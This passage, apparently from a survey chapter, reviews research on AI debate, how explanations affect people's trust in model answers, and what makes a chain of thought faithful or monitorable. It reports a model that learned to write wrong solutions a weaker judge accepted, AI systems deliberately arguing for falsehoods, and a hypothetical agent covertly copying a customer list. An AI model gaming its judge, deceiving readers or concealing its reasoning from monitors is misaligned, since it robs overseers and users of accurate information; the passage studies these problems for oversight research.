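Experiments before 2025 gave mixed results, and debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Two newer experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In the 140 sessions where the single adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

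Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific subjects such as mirror life. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and again a single adviser gave no improvement. The gain looks large partly because people started below the 50% expected from guessing, and 57.6% is not much better than guessing for anyone who has to rely on the verdict. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

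AI judges gained less in the same experiments. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already answer most of the questions, so this was not a good test of whether debate can help a judge that lacks the knowledge to answer alone.

Elasky and colleagues give the best account so far of when a critic helps an AI judge. They tested critique on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. In three pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic. In the other two, the critic did not help. To be useful, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Without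 a critic, gpt-oss-20B, one of the judges that did not benefit, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%, because it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Where critique helped, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from further rounds of argument. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The researchers could also tell which answers were right on these tasks, which people cannot do in the cases where they most need help.

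The adversarial format of debate may make judging harder for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. These results come from a single pair of advisers, and two advisers that share a mistake could easily agree on it.

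Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has thousands of chances to discover what a judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Its rewards soon rose while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise its own solutions as an opponent, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. They had to limit the length of the critiques, because otherwise the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, whether or not the solution was right.

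### When an explanation helps with checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argued that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer. Improvement here means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. It isn't enough for her to do better than she would unaided, because she could do that by accepting everything a more accurate system tells her.

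Fok and Weld supported their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. Explanations made the answer easy to verify in five of them, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, working together did not produce that improvement. The remaining three were unclear, because people did just as well when they saw only the answer and the system's confidence in it. The systems in these experiments are now old. The pattern is also less impressive because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Their argument does fit the finding that AI judges benefit from a critic only if they check its claims.

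If a system says that a maze has a way through and draws the path, a person can check the answer by following the path with a finger to see whether it crosses a wall. She can do this even if the system is better at mazes than she is, because finding a path can take a long search but following one is easy. If the path crosses a wall, she has learned only that this path fails, and there may be another.

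A small change to the question makes the same explanation nearly useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the system says which is nearest to the start. A path to that exit shows that it can be reached, but not that the others are further away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help, since a person could compare their lengths, but the person would still have to trust that each path was the shortest.

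A diagnosis falls in between. If a system detects lung cancer in a scan but highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust it. The diagnosis may still be correct, though, and a doctor who rejects it because of the mark may send a sick patient home. A highlight inside the lung is reassuring, but it doesn't confirm cancer, because the system can have a sensible reason for its answer and still be wrong. The doctor with the heart patient can look at the trace and confirm that the ST segment is flat, which is worth doing but doesn't settle whether he has heart disease. An explanation that named a test that could settle it would help her more.

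A person cannot verify a forecast at the time they have to act on it. A court may want to know whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released, and an explanation of the system's prediction can list his age and previous convictions. The judge can check those facts, but not whether he will reoffend, which depends partly on things nobody has recorded. Even the outcome proves little about a single forecast. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applicants with identical details and the same prediction, one of whom repays while the other defaults. The prediction cannot have been right for both, though the system had no data that distinguished them.

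The argument seems right about the maze and the forecast. It is harder to test on the diagnosis, because Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree and count an explanation as helping with it if it exposes a bad reason. If everything that helps a person decide correctly counts as verification, the claim is true by definition. The claim is most useful as a question to ask before demanding an explanation, namely what the person could check with it that she couldn't check before.

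They also concluded that faithfulness matters much less than verifiability when somebody has to accept or reject a single answer. A correct path through the maze is just as useful if the system found it some other way. But they agreed that faithful explanations can help people debug a system, audit it, or learn over time when to rely on it. Their argument also doesn't cover CK's case, because she was contesting a score, not deciding whether to accept one.

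### Trusting a record instead

Some philosophers think people can be justified in believing an answer they can neither check nor understand. Paul Humphreys, in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. If her own limits make it impossible for her to know, the process is *essentially* opaque to her. Large computer simulations are essentially opaque to everyone because nobody could follow all the calculations, but scientists use them anyway.

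Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this practice in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They called their view computational reliabilism. It holds that a scientist may believe a simulation's result because a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to follow the process, but she needs evidence that it is reliable. That evidence can come from tests of the program and the model behind it, from finding that the result holds under different assumptions, from past successes and failures, and from expert knowledge. Their view is close to London's argument about aspirin.

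Simulations are easier to check than language models because scientists choose the equations and can test whether the program solves them correctly. Nobody wrote the procedure that a language model follows, so trust in the model has to rest much more heavily on its track record.

A system's good record can be enough reason to accept its answer without checking it. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. When she is unsure, she should accept the system's answer, and that is still the right decision even if the answer turns out to be wrong. But if she always defers, she adds nothing and will accept all of the system's mistakes.

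The record does not help her in cases unlike those it covers. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera with automatic exposure, which usually works well but can set the wrong exposure for a snowy landscape. Experienced photographers recognise the snow and override the camera. Users of a language model often do not know which cases are unusual, and a company may replace the model behind a product with a new one that has almost no record.

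Rare failures are also hard to detect from a system's record. A system that has answered 300 independent questions without a mistake could still be wrong about 1% of the time, since a system with that error rate would answer all 300 correctly about one time in 20. This hardly matters for a system that suggests films, but for one that helps to run a hospital, a person would want a far longer record, and somebody would have to check every answer in it.

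People cannot build a record of a system's accuracy from answers they have not managed to check. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts in a day, but mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest, so the model's error rate cannot be inferred from the 0.4% withdrawn. An AI judge could do the checking, but people would need a record of its accuracy too, and that record can go out of date. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment never changed, but its verdicts became less accurate as the model it was judging learned what the judge would accept.

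## Answers that look right and answers that are right

A person who can't check an answer, and has no long record of the system's accuracy to go by, has to judge the answer by what is on the screen. An explanation gives her more to judge, and it might contain a slip that exposes a wrong answer. It might also just make her more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Researchers can tell these effects apart by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

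### Counting what people accept

A test of an explanation has to measure how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The explanation is informative if it widens the gap between these two rates, and only persuasive if it raises both by the same amount.

The overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether explanations lead people to accept more right answers or more wrong ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, half of them wrong, and people accept 60. When the system adds explanations, they accept 70. The ten extra answers could all be right, in which case the explanations helped a lot, or they could all be wrong. A company that reports only the rise from 60% to 70% has shown that explanations make people accept more answers, but has given no evidence that those answers were right.

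False trust is the share of the accepted answers that are in fact wrong. If 30 of the 70 are wrong, false trust is 30/70, or 43%. In general,

false trust = wW / (wW + (1 − w)R),

where w is the share of the system's answers that are wrong, W is the rate at which people accept wrong answers, and R is the rate at which they accept right ones.

Because w is in the formula, false trust depends on the system as well as the reader. Someone who accepts 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones has a false trust of 42% if half the answers are wrong, but under 4% if one in 20 is, although her judgement is no better. Comparing false trust therefore makes sense only between groups who see equally accurate answers. False trust can also be low because a reader rejects too much. Someone who accepts only the one answer she is sure of may have a false trust of zero, but she gets almost no use out of the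 system.

Much of the research uses the term over-reliance, which Sun describes as accepting incorrect output or inappropriately leaving a decision to an AI system. Researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance, which means rejecting good answers, though *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that it can be just as harmful.

### Exam problems that most participants could not solve

The most direct test of these questions for reasoning models comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, since anyone who can solve it doesn't need the explanation. So they recruited people who had finished high school and used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam.

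Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. Four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly, so they had some reason to read carefully.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third a summary of the trace by a different model, which is close to what users of commercial products get. For the other two groups, the researchers gave the finished answer to the model DeepSeek V3. In the one-sided condition, they told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't. In the two-sided condition, they asked it why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

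| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | False trust | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
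| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Half the answers were wrong, so the overall acceptance rate is the average of the rates for right and wrong answers. The rate for wrong answers is therefore twice the overall rate minus the rate for right ones. For the reasoning trace, that is 2 × 64.5 − 75.0 = 54.0%. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates for right answers, which would put acceptance of wrong answers at 53% with the trace and 57% with the one-sided explanation. The discrepancies between the tables are too small to affect the argument.

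A participant who guessed would be correct half the time and have a false trust of about 50%. People who saw only the answer did barely better, as one would expect when they had so little to assess. Even in the best conditions, people misjudged about four in ten answers, and about four in ten of the answers they accepted were wrong.

### Did the reasoning traces only persuade?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati conclude in their abstract that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their own figures don't support this for the trace, since a purely persuasive text would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers, compared with 60.4% among people who saw only the answer, but the two groups accepted wrong answers at the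 same rate.

The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation somewhat better, since that explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points. But it raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14 points. The paper also says that only the two-sided explanation brought false trust below the level for the answer alone, but all four kinds of explanation did.

Palod and colleagues are right to worry about the traces for another reason. The traces did not help people catch wrong answers. People who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they did better overall only because they rejected fewer right ones. A hospital that cares mainly about avoiding wrong diagnoses would get no protection from the traces.

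These comparisons rest on small numbers. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the 95% confidence interval for the trace's 54.0% runs from 44% to 63%. The published significance tests compare each condition with the two-sided explanation, so none tests the trace against the answer alone. The trace probably did improve judgments of right answers, but a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent puts the improvement anywhere from 2 to 28 percentage points.

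Only two of the twelve published tests on people's judgments were statistically significant at the usual threshold. People with the two-sided explanation judged more accurately than people with the answer alone, and people with the one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people with the two-sided one. People with the two-sided explanation also accepted fewer wrong answers than people with the answer alone, 46.9% against 54.2%, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the two-sided explanation's advantage over the trace. Four of the eight problems were the same for every participant, and comparing results on those four alone would have been cleaner, but the paper reports only pooled results.

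Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. Some could, so the pooled figures include cases in which nobody needed an explanation. On problems that people said they could not solve, false trust was 54.3% with the answer alone, 53.6% with the one-sided explanation, 45.9% with the two-sided one and 43.9% with the trace. These groups are even smaller, but they contain the people the experiment was designed to study. For them, the one-sided explanation seems nearly useless, and the trace seems at least as good as the two-sided explanation.

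The trace may have helped because a wrong answer usually comes from a wrong step, and a person with school mathematics will sometimes notice it. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model got its answer, and 35.6% when they said it hadn't. Most of the answers in the second group were wrong, so participants' sense that something was off was somewhat informative. It would be less informative if models became better at writing convincing steps towards wrong answers, which some kinds of training encourage.

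### More agreement, but no better decisions

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge things that have no answer key. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the study, the proposals were entries in a health equity competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. Screeners had to decide which entries were good enough for the next round.

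Some screeners worked alone. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to pass or fail the proposal, and a third group also saw GPT-4's explanation for it. Screeners who had the AI's help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI help made better decisions than the screeners who worked alone. Adding explanations made screeners follow the recommendations more often than seeing the recommendations alone, but it didn't improve their decisions.

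GPT-4's advice was useful, but its reasons did not measurably improve the decisions. This is a little surprising, because following a good adviser more closely ought to improve decisions. The extra agreement may have come mostly in cases where the AI was no better than the screener. The earlier version of the study suggests this. Screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it gave reasons, but the explanations made no significant difference on objective criteria, which screeners could check against the application.

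This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer. A screener can check whether a proposal includes a prototype, but she has only the AI's argument for a claim that an idea lacks originality. Experts were as susceptible as other screeners, though "expert" here meant any MIT Solve employee, sponsor or reviewer.

Lane and colleagues also saw signs that the explanations might lead screeners to reject promising but unconventional proposals. Such mistakes would be hard to discover, because rejected proposals are less likely to be tried.

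The same pattern appears in experiments where researchers know the right answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations on their own increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, so the result isn't limited to hard exams or matters of taste.

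### Good explanations for wrong answers

Asking a system to explain a wrong answer often invites it to defend the mistake. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that people who read ChatGPT's explanations judged less accurately when the explanation was wrong. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested the more extreme case in which the system deliberately argues for a falsehood.

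In one experiment, 589 participants each rated 20 statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", received feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. Some participants got only a label saying that the statement was true or false, while others also got an explanation. Each participant received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback. False labels changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, so people believed more false headlines and doubted more true ones. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than the honest ones.

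The comparison with honest explanations may be less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers measured how far people's beliefs moved, and an honest explanation can hardly move someone who already believes a true statement. The comparison with bare labels doesn't have this problem and is more useful for deciding whether a system should explain itself.

Danry and colleagues found that participants gave less credence to explanations that did not logically support the conclusion, which weakened the deception. Suppose a system claims that a city has banned bicycles. If the reason it gives is that the city has a lot of cars, a reader can see that this proves nothing, even if she has never heard of the city. If the reason is that the council voted for the ban in March, it does support the claim, and she has to look it up to find out that there was no vote. People can often catch bad logic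 just by reading, but they need knowledge or a source to catch false facts. Checking the logic will presumably protect readers less as models make fewer logical mistakes.

A misleading explanation can consist largely of true facts. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI assistant defending the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The assistant blames greenhouse gas emissions on two processes, lyophilization and chromatography. Vaccine manufacturers do use both, so a reader who looked them up might trust the rest of the explanation, but there is no evidence that they produce significant emissions.

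*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Rankel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether arguments can mislead people even on a subject they know well, in this case common sense. The study used 100 everyday questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, argue for and against both. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The right answer was the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share their bedrooms. Participants rated how plausible each answer was on a five-point scale from "impossible" to "very likely".

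Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point. More surprisingly, they lowered the ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general questions. People could answer these questions well by themselves, but the arguments made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones.

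Palta and colleagues suggest that people don't expect anyone to argue for the obvious. If someone argues that a dropped glass might break, a listener may wonder whether it is in doubt. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so different raters could explain part of the change. But they would not explain why the effect also depended on the direction of the argument.

### Can readers recognise a faithful explanation?

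The evidence so far suggests that people can't tell which explanations describe how the system reached its answer, though they might still benefit from explanations if they could. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. For the one-sided explanation, 83.0% of responses were yes, the highest figure in the experiment. But DeepSeek V3 wrote that explanation after DeepSeek R1 had produced the answer, and V3 hadn't seen R1's reasoning. The trace R1 wrote before giving its answer got the lowest figure, 56.5%.

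This result shows that people can feel they understand how a system reached an answer after reading a text by a different model. It doesn't show that they prefer unfaithful explanations to faithful ones, because the trace may not be a faithful explanation either. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, in which people rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones when they saw each on its own.

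*Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning* (Aziz, 2026), a master's thesis on systems that detect hate speech, reports almost no correlation between participants' ratings of how faithful an explanation was and the thesis's measure of faithfulness. Participants also trusted wrong classifications nearly as much as right ones. The evidence is weak because there were only eight participants, and because Aziz counted an explanation as faithful if it matched the words that human annotators had marked as the reasons for a label, even though a system can reach the same label because of different words.

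Readers are also likely to fail because a true explanation and a false one can have identical text. If two systems refuse a loan and both give the applicant's low income as the reason, the explanation may be true of one system and false of the other, and careful reading won't reveal which is which.

### When explanations make checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. If reading the explanation is almost as much work as doing the task, they skip it and accept the answer. In experiments with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze.

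This is more consistent with the results above than it may seem. Palod and colleagues chose problems that most of their participants couldn't check with reasonable effort. Similarly, the reasons that most influenced MIT Solve's screeners were about subjective criteria, which left little to check. None of these experiments shows what happens when an explanation makes checking easy.

Kim and colleagues come closer to testing this with a language model. Explanations on their own made people rely more on wrong answers, but people relied on those answers less when the response cited sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies. People can check an answer against its sources, and they can notice an inconsistency just by reading the explanation. But training a model to write more coherent explanations may remove these warning signs without making its answers more accurate.

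People do not always check answers, even when they can. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2024 experiment in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less, and did worse, when they had access to an AI system. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people completed tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible misinformation planted by the researchers. Those who relied too much on the chatbot kept going back to its replies throughout the task, which might look like diligence to an observer but doesn't reveal that a reply is false.

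### What lowered false trust, and at what cost

Two-sided explanations produced the lowest rate of false trust in Palod and colleagues' experiment, 40.9% compared with 47.3% for the answer alone. They resemble the debates between AI systems that have helped human judges in other experiments, except that a single model writes both sides and neither side replies to the other. The objections can be quite weak. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the model warned that someone might misapply a symmetry rule or get a sign wrong, but did not claim that this had happened. Such objections may still help if readers notice that the model has found nothing specific to criticise, though the experiment did not test this.

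The drawback is that people also reject right answers. Suppose a more accurate system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the exam experiment. With the reasoning trace, they would accept 54 wrong answers and reject 225 right ones. With the two-sided explanation, they would accept 47 wrong answers and reject 291 right ones. They would therefore accept seven fewer wrong answers but reject 66 more right ones. That may be worth it for drug doses, but not where a wrong answer does little harm. The calculation is only an illustration, since people would probably accept more answers from a system they knew was usually right, and the difference between the two conditions may be due to chance.

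Two-sided explanations may do most harm to people who already know the answer. Participants in the exam experiment who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, but 61.5% when they also saw arguments on both sides. These groups were small, but Palta and colleagues' results are consistent with this pattern. When their participants read arguments for and against each answer, the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 0.97 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the general ones. A cardiologist reading about an ordinary heart trace might therefore be better off without the arguments, while a general practitioner facing a rare condition might benefit from them.

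Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", which limited access to the AI's recommendation so that people had to reason for themselves. Participants relied less on wrong advice in decisions about healthy food, but they found the task more demanding. Danry and colleagues note that this could put people off using such systems.

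Later attempts to reduce over-reliance on language models have had mixed results. Jessica Bo and colleagues (2025) tried three methods. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, each method worked in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at deciding when to rely on the system. In some conditions, they became more confident after making a bad decision.

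Having an AI check the reasoning does not remove the problem, because reasoning text can mislead the checker too. Exame (2026) reported a UK AI Security Institute result to this effect in November. Citing sources seems the easiest of these remedies, because it lets the reader check the answer without adding an argument for it. The reader still has to open the source and see whether it supports the answer, and an original proof or a forecast may have no source to open.

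## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Experiments on false trust show how explanations affect readers, but they can't show whether an explanation is accurate, which requires a standard that doesn't depend on the reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) tried to supply one for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They called an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They had much smaller models in mind than today's, but researchers still use their terms when they debate explanations.

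Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to separate faithfulness from plausibility, because other researchers kept confusing the two. Some researchers said "fidelity" or "accountability" where others said "faithfulness", and many papers never stated which property they were testing. To show why the distinction matters, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing to give her, because she would base a legal decision on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

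### Why readers cannot rate it

People can't tell how faithful an explanation is by reading it, because they would need to know how the model reached its answer, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that readers' ratings measure plausibility, whatever the researchers asked readers to rate.

They object for the same reason to scoring an explanation against one written by a person. Suppose annotators mark the insult in a hateful comment as the reason for its label. A model that based its label on the commenter's username could still get full marks by highlighting the insult. The annotators marked what *should* determine the label, which may not be what the model used.

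An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But the explanations would all be unfaithful, because the highlighted text played no part in producing the answers.

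The argument rules out relying on opinions about the text, but people can still investigate the system, for example by changing a patient's age and running the model again. It is hard to say what such a test proves.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that the tests then in use rested on three assumptions, which they set out without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If it holds, a method that gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions must be unfaithful. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter used this idea in 2019 to examine attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that many researchers had taken to show which words it relied on. They trained models to copy another model's answers while producing different weights. The assumption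 also supports tests of whether an explanation lets someone reproduce the model's decisions.

Taken literally, the model assumption is false. One program multiplies a number by 5, and another multiplies it by 10 and halves the result. They always give the same answer, but faithful explanations of them should differ, and the test would penalize the explanations for that difference.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore looks suspect if it cites chest pain for one patient and blood pressure for a nearly identical one who gets the same diagnosis. One published test adds a constant to the input and checks whether the explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Such tests are harder with language, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. The assumption can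 also fail. A bank with a separate rule for applicants under 25 may refuse a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old with identical finances for different reasons.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Tests that erase words rely on it. If an explanation highlights "dull" as the reason a model classed a film review as negative, researchers delete "dull" and see whether the classification changes. They can also delete the words that supposedly didn't matter and check that it stays the same. But if the review calls the film "dull and badly acted", deleting either criticism may change nothing because the other is enough, and the test would then suggest that neither mattered.

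All of these tests are better at catching unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones, because a single counterexample can count against a method, while confirming it would take a vast number of cases. Even a counterexample needs checking, since the assumptions can fail.

### Why it comes in degrees

An explanation of a few sentences leaves out almost everything about a computation with billions of steps. There are far more possible computations than short explanations, so many different computations must share an explanation, which can't describe each of them exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expected any explanation method to be unfaithful in some cases, and thought it unproductive to keep publishing proofs that particular methods were not perfectly faithful. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for a scale on which a method could be faithful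 enough for a particular use. A method might be faithful enough for explaining models that classify film reviews but not models that answer questions, or only for some kinds of input.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) offers one such scale. For each concept in a question, such as a patient's age, it compares how much the concept affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanations cite it as an influence. The better the two match across concepts, the more faithful the explanations. Suppose changing the age alters the answer in half of all trials, but only a tenth of the explanations cite age. Suppose also that changing the cholesterol level almost never alters the answer, but most explanations cite it. The score would be low even if chest pain did affect the answer and every explanation cited it.

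A score like this describes how a model generally behaves, which helps a hospital choose between two models. It is less useful to a patient who wants to know whether the explanation she received is accurate.

### Right answers and faithful explanations

Right and wrong answers can each come with a faithful or an unfaithful explanation. In the invented cases below, someone asks a model whether 91 is prime. It isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91.

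| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: 91 is not prime** | "It equals 7 × 13." The model did find the factor 7. | "It equals 7 × 13." The model actually answered no because the wording of the question hinted at it. |
| **Wrong answer: 91 is prime** | "It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5." Those were the only numbers the model tested. | "It isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7." The model tested nothing and went by the final 1, which many primes have. |

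The explanations for the right answer are word for word the same. A reader can confirm the answer by multiplying 7 by 13, but she still won't know whether the model would have got it without the hint, which matters when she asks about another number.

When the answer is wrong, the faithful explanation shows that the model's mistake was not going on to 7. The unfaithful explanation contains a false statement that a careful reader could catch, but it would lead a developer to look for a fault in how the model divides by 7, even though the model never did any division.

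### What an explanation may leave out

Completeness measures how many of the factors that influenced an answer appear in its explanation. If a lender's score depends on payment history, income and, very slightly, district, an explanation that cites only payment history and income is incomplete but contains nothing false. An explanation can also be complete but partly false, for example if it lists all three factors and adds the applicant's job title, which had no effect.

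Researchers disagree about whether an incomplete explanation is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain of thought to be complete and sound, with steps that are causally relevant and a conclusion that depends on them. But they ask only for the critical causes, and accept that a text can be informative without matching every internal computation. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects that nobody expects human explanations to mention every influence on a decision.

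The objection is fair for minor influences, but it doesn't excuse leaving out the patient's age when age decided the diagnosis, because the reader will then believe the listed factors were enough to produce the answer. Omissions are also harder to discover than additions, because she can test every factor on the list but won't think to test one that nobody mentioned.

Leaving something out of an explanation is different from making something up, as Exame points out in its report on work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava. They found that a cue can shape a model's written steps without being named in them.

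Monitorability is a separate property. It is how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect unwanted behaviour. Suppose an AI agent that is meant to tidy a company's files writes that it will copy the customer list to an outside server as a backup. That sentence is enough for a security team to stop the agent, even if backup is not its real reason. The chain of thought would be monitorable but unfaithful about the motive. A chain of thought can also be faithful but not monitorable, if it contains everything that led to the action in a form no reader can follow.

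### Producing an answer and describing how

Researchers also use "faithful" for two different relations between a text and an answer. A text is *causally* faithful if it helped produce the answer. It has *explanatory* faithfulness, which Mayne and colleagues study, if it accurately describes what produced the answer, whether or not the text itself helped.

*CASE* (2026) has the strictest causal definition. A model is faithful if the question influences the answer only through the chain of thought. Writing z for the question, x for the reasoning text and y for the answer, this means

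p(y | z, x) = p(y | x).

One condition for faithfulness is that, once the reasoning text is given, the question makes no further difference to how likely each answer is. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also requires that changing the text changes the answer. This excludes reasoning that only agrees with an answer the model took straight from the question. *RFEval* (2026) combines a causal test with a consistency test. The consistency test requires the model to acknowledge the change if it gives a different answer from the one its reasoning supports.

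A text can meet the causal definition without explaining anything. Suppose a model's whole chain of thought for the perimeter problem is "It's 30", and the model then copies the 30 into its answer. The answer depends entirely on the text, but the text doesn't describe how the model got 30. *CASE* itself warns that forcing the text alone to determine the answer can produce traces that just reveal the answer.

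An explanation can be accurate without having helped cause the answer it explains. MYCIN, a diagnostic program from the 1970s, accurately listed the rules that had led to a diagnosis, but it did so after making the diagnosis, so the list can't have helped cause it. The same timing applies to every post-hoc explanation, so if an explanation had to help cause an answer to be faithful, all post-hoc explanations would be unfaithful by definition. According to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), some researchers do define faithfulness by causal dependence, while others hold that a text can be faithful without it.

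Which kind of faithfulness matters depends on who is asking for the explanation. CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract, had a right to learn the procedure actually applied to her data, and it made no difference to her whether the text explaining it had helped to calculate her score. A team watching an AI agent for dangerous plans has more use for causal faithfulness, because if a plan has to go through the text, the team has a chance of seeing it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that sufficiently long chains of reasoning must go through the text because of how nearly all leading models are built.

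Causal faithfulness may become rarer. Mayne and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will work out more of the answer before they write anything, so fewer of their explanations will have helped to produce it. They conclude that researchers should care about an explanation's accuracy whether or not it helped cause the answer.

### Ten seconds of memory

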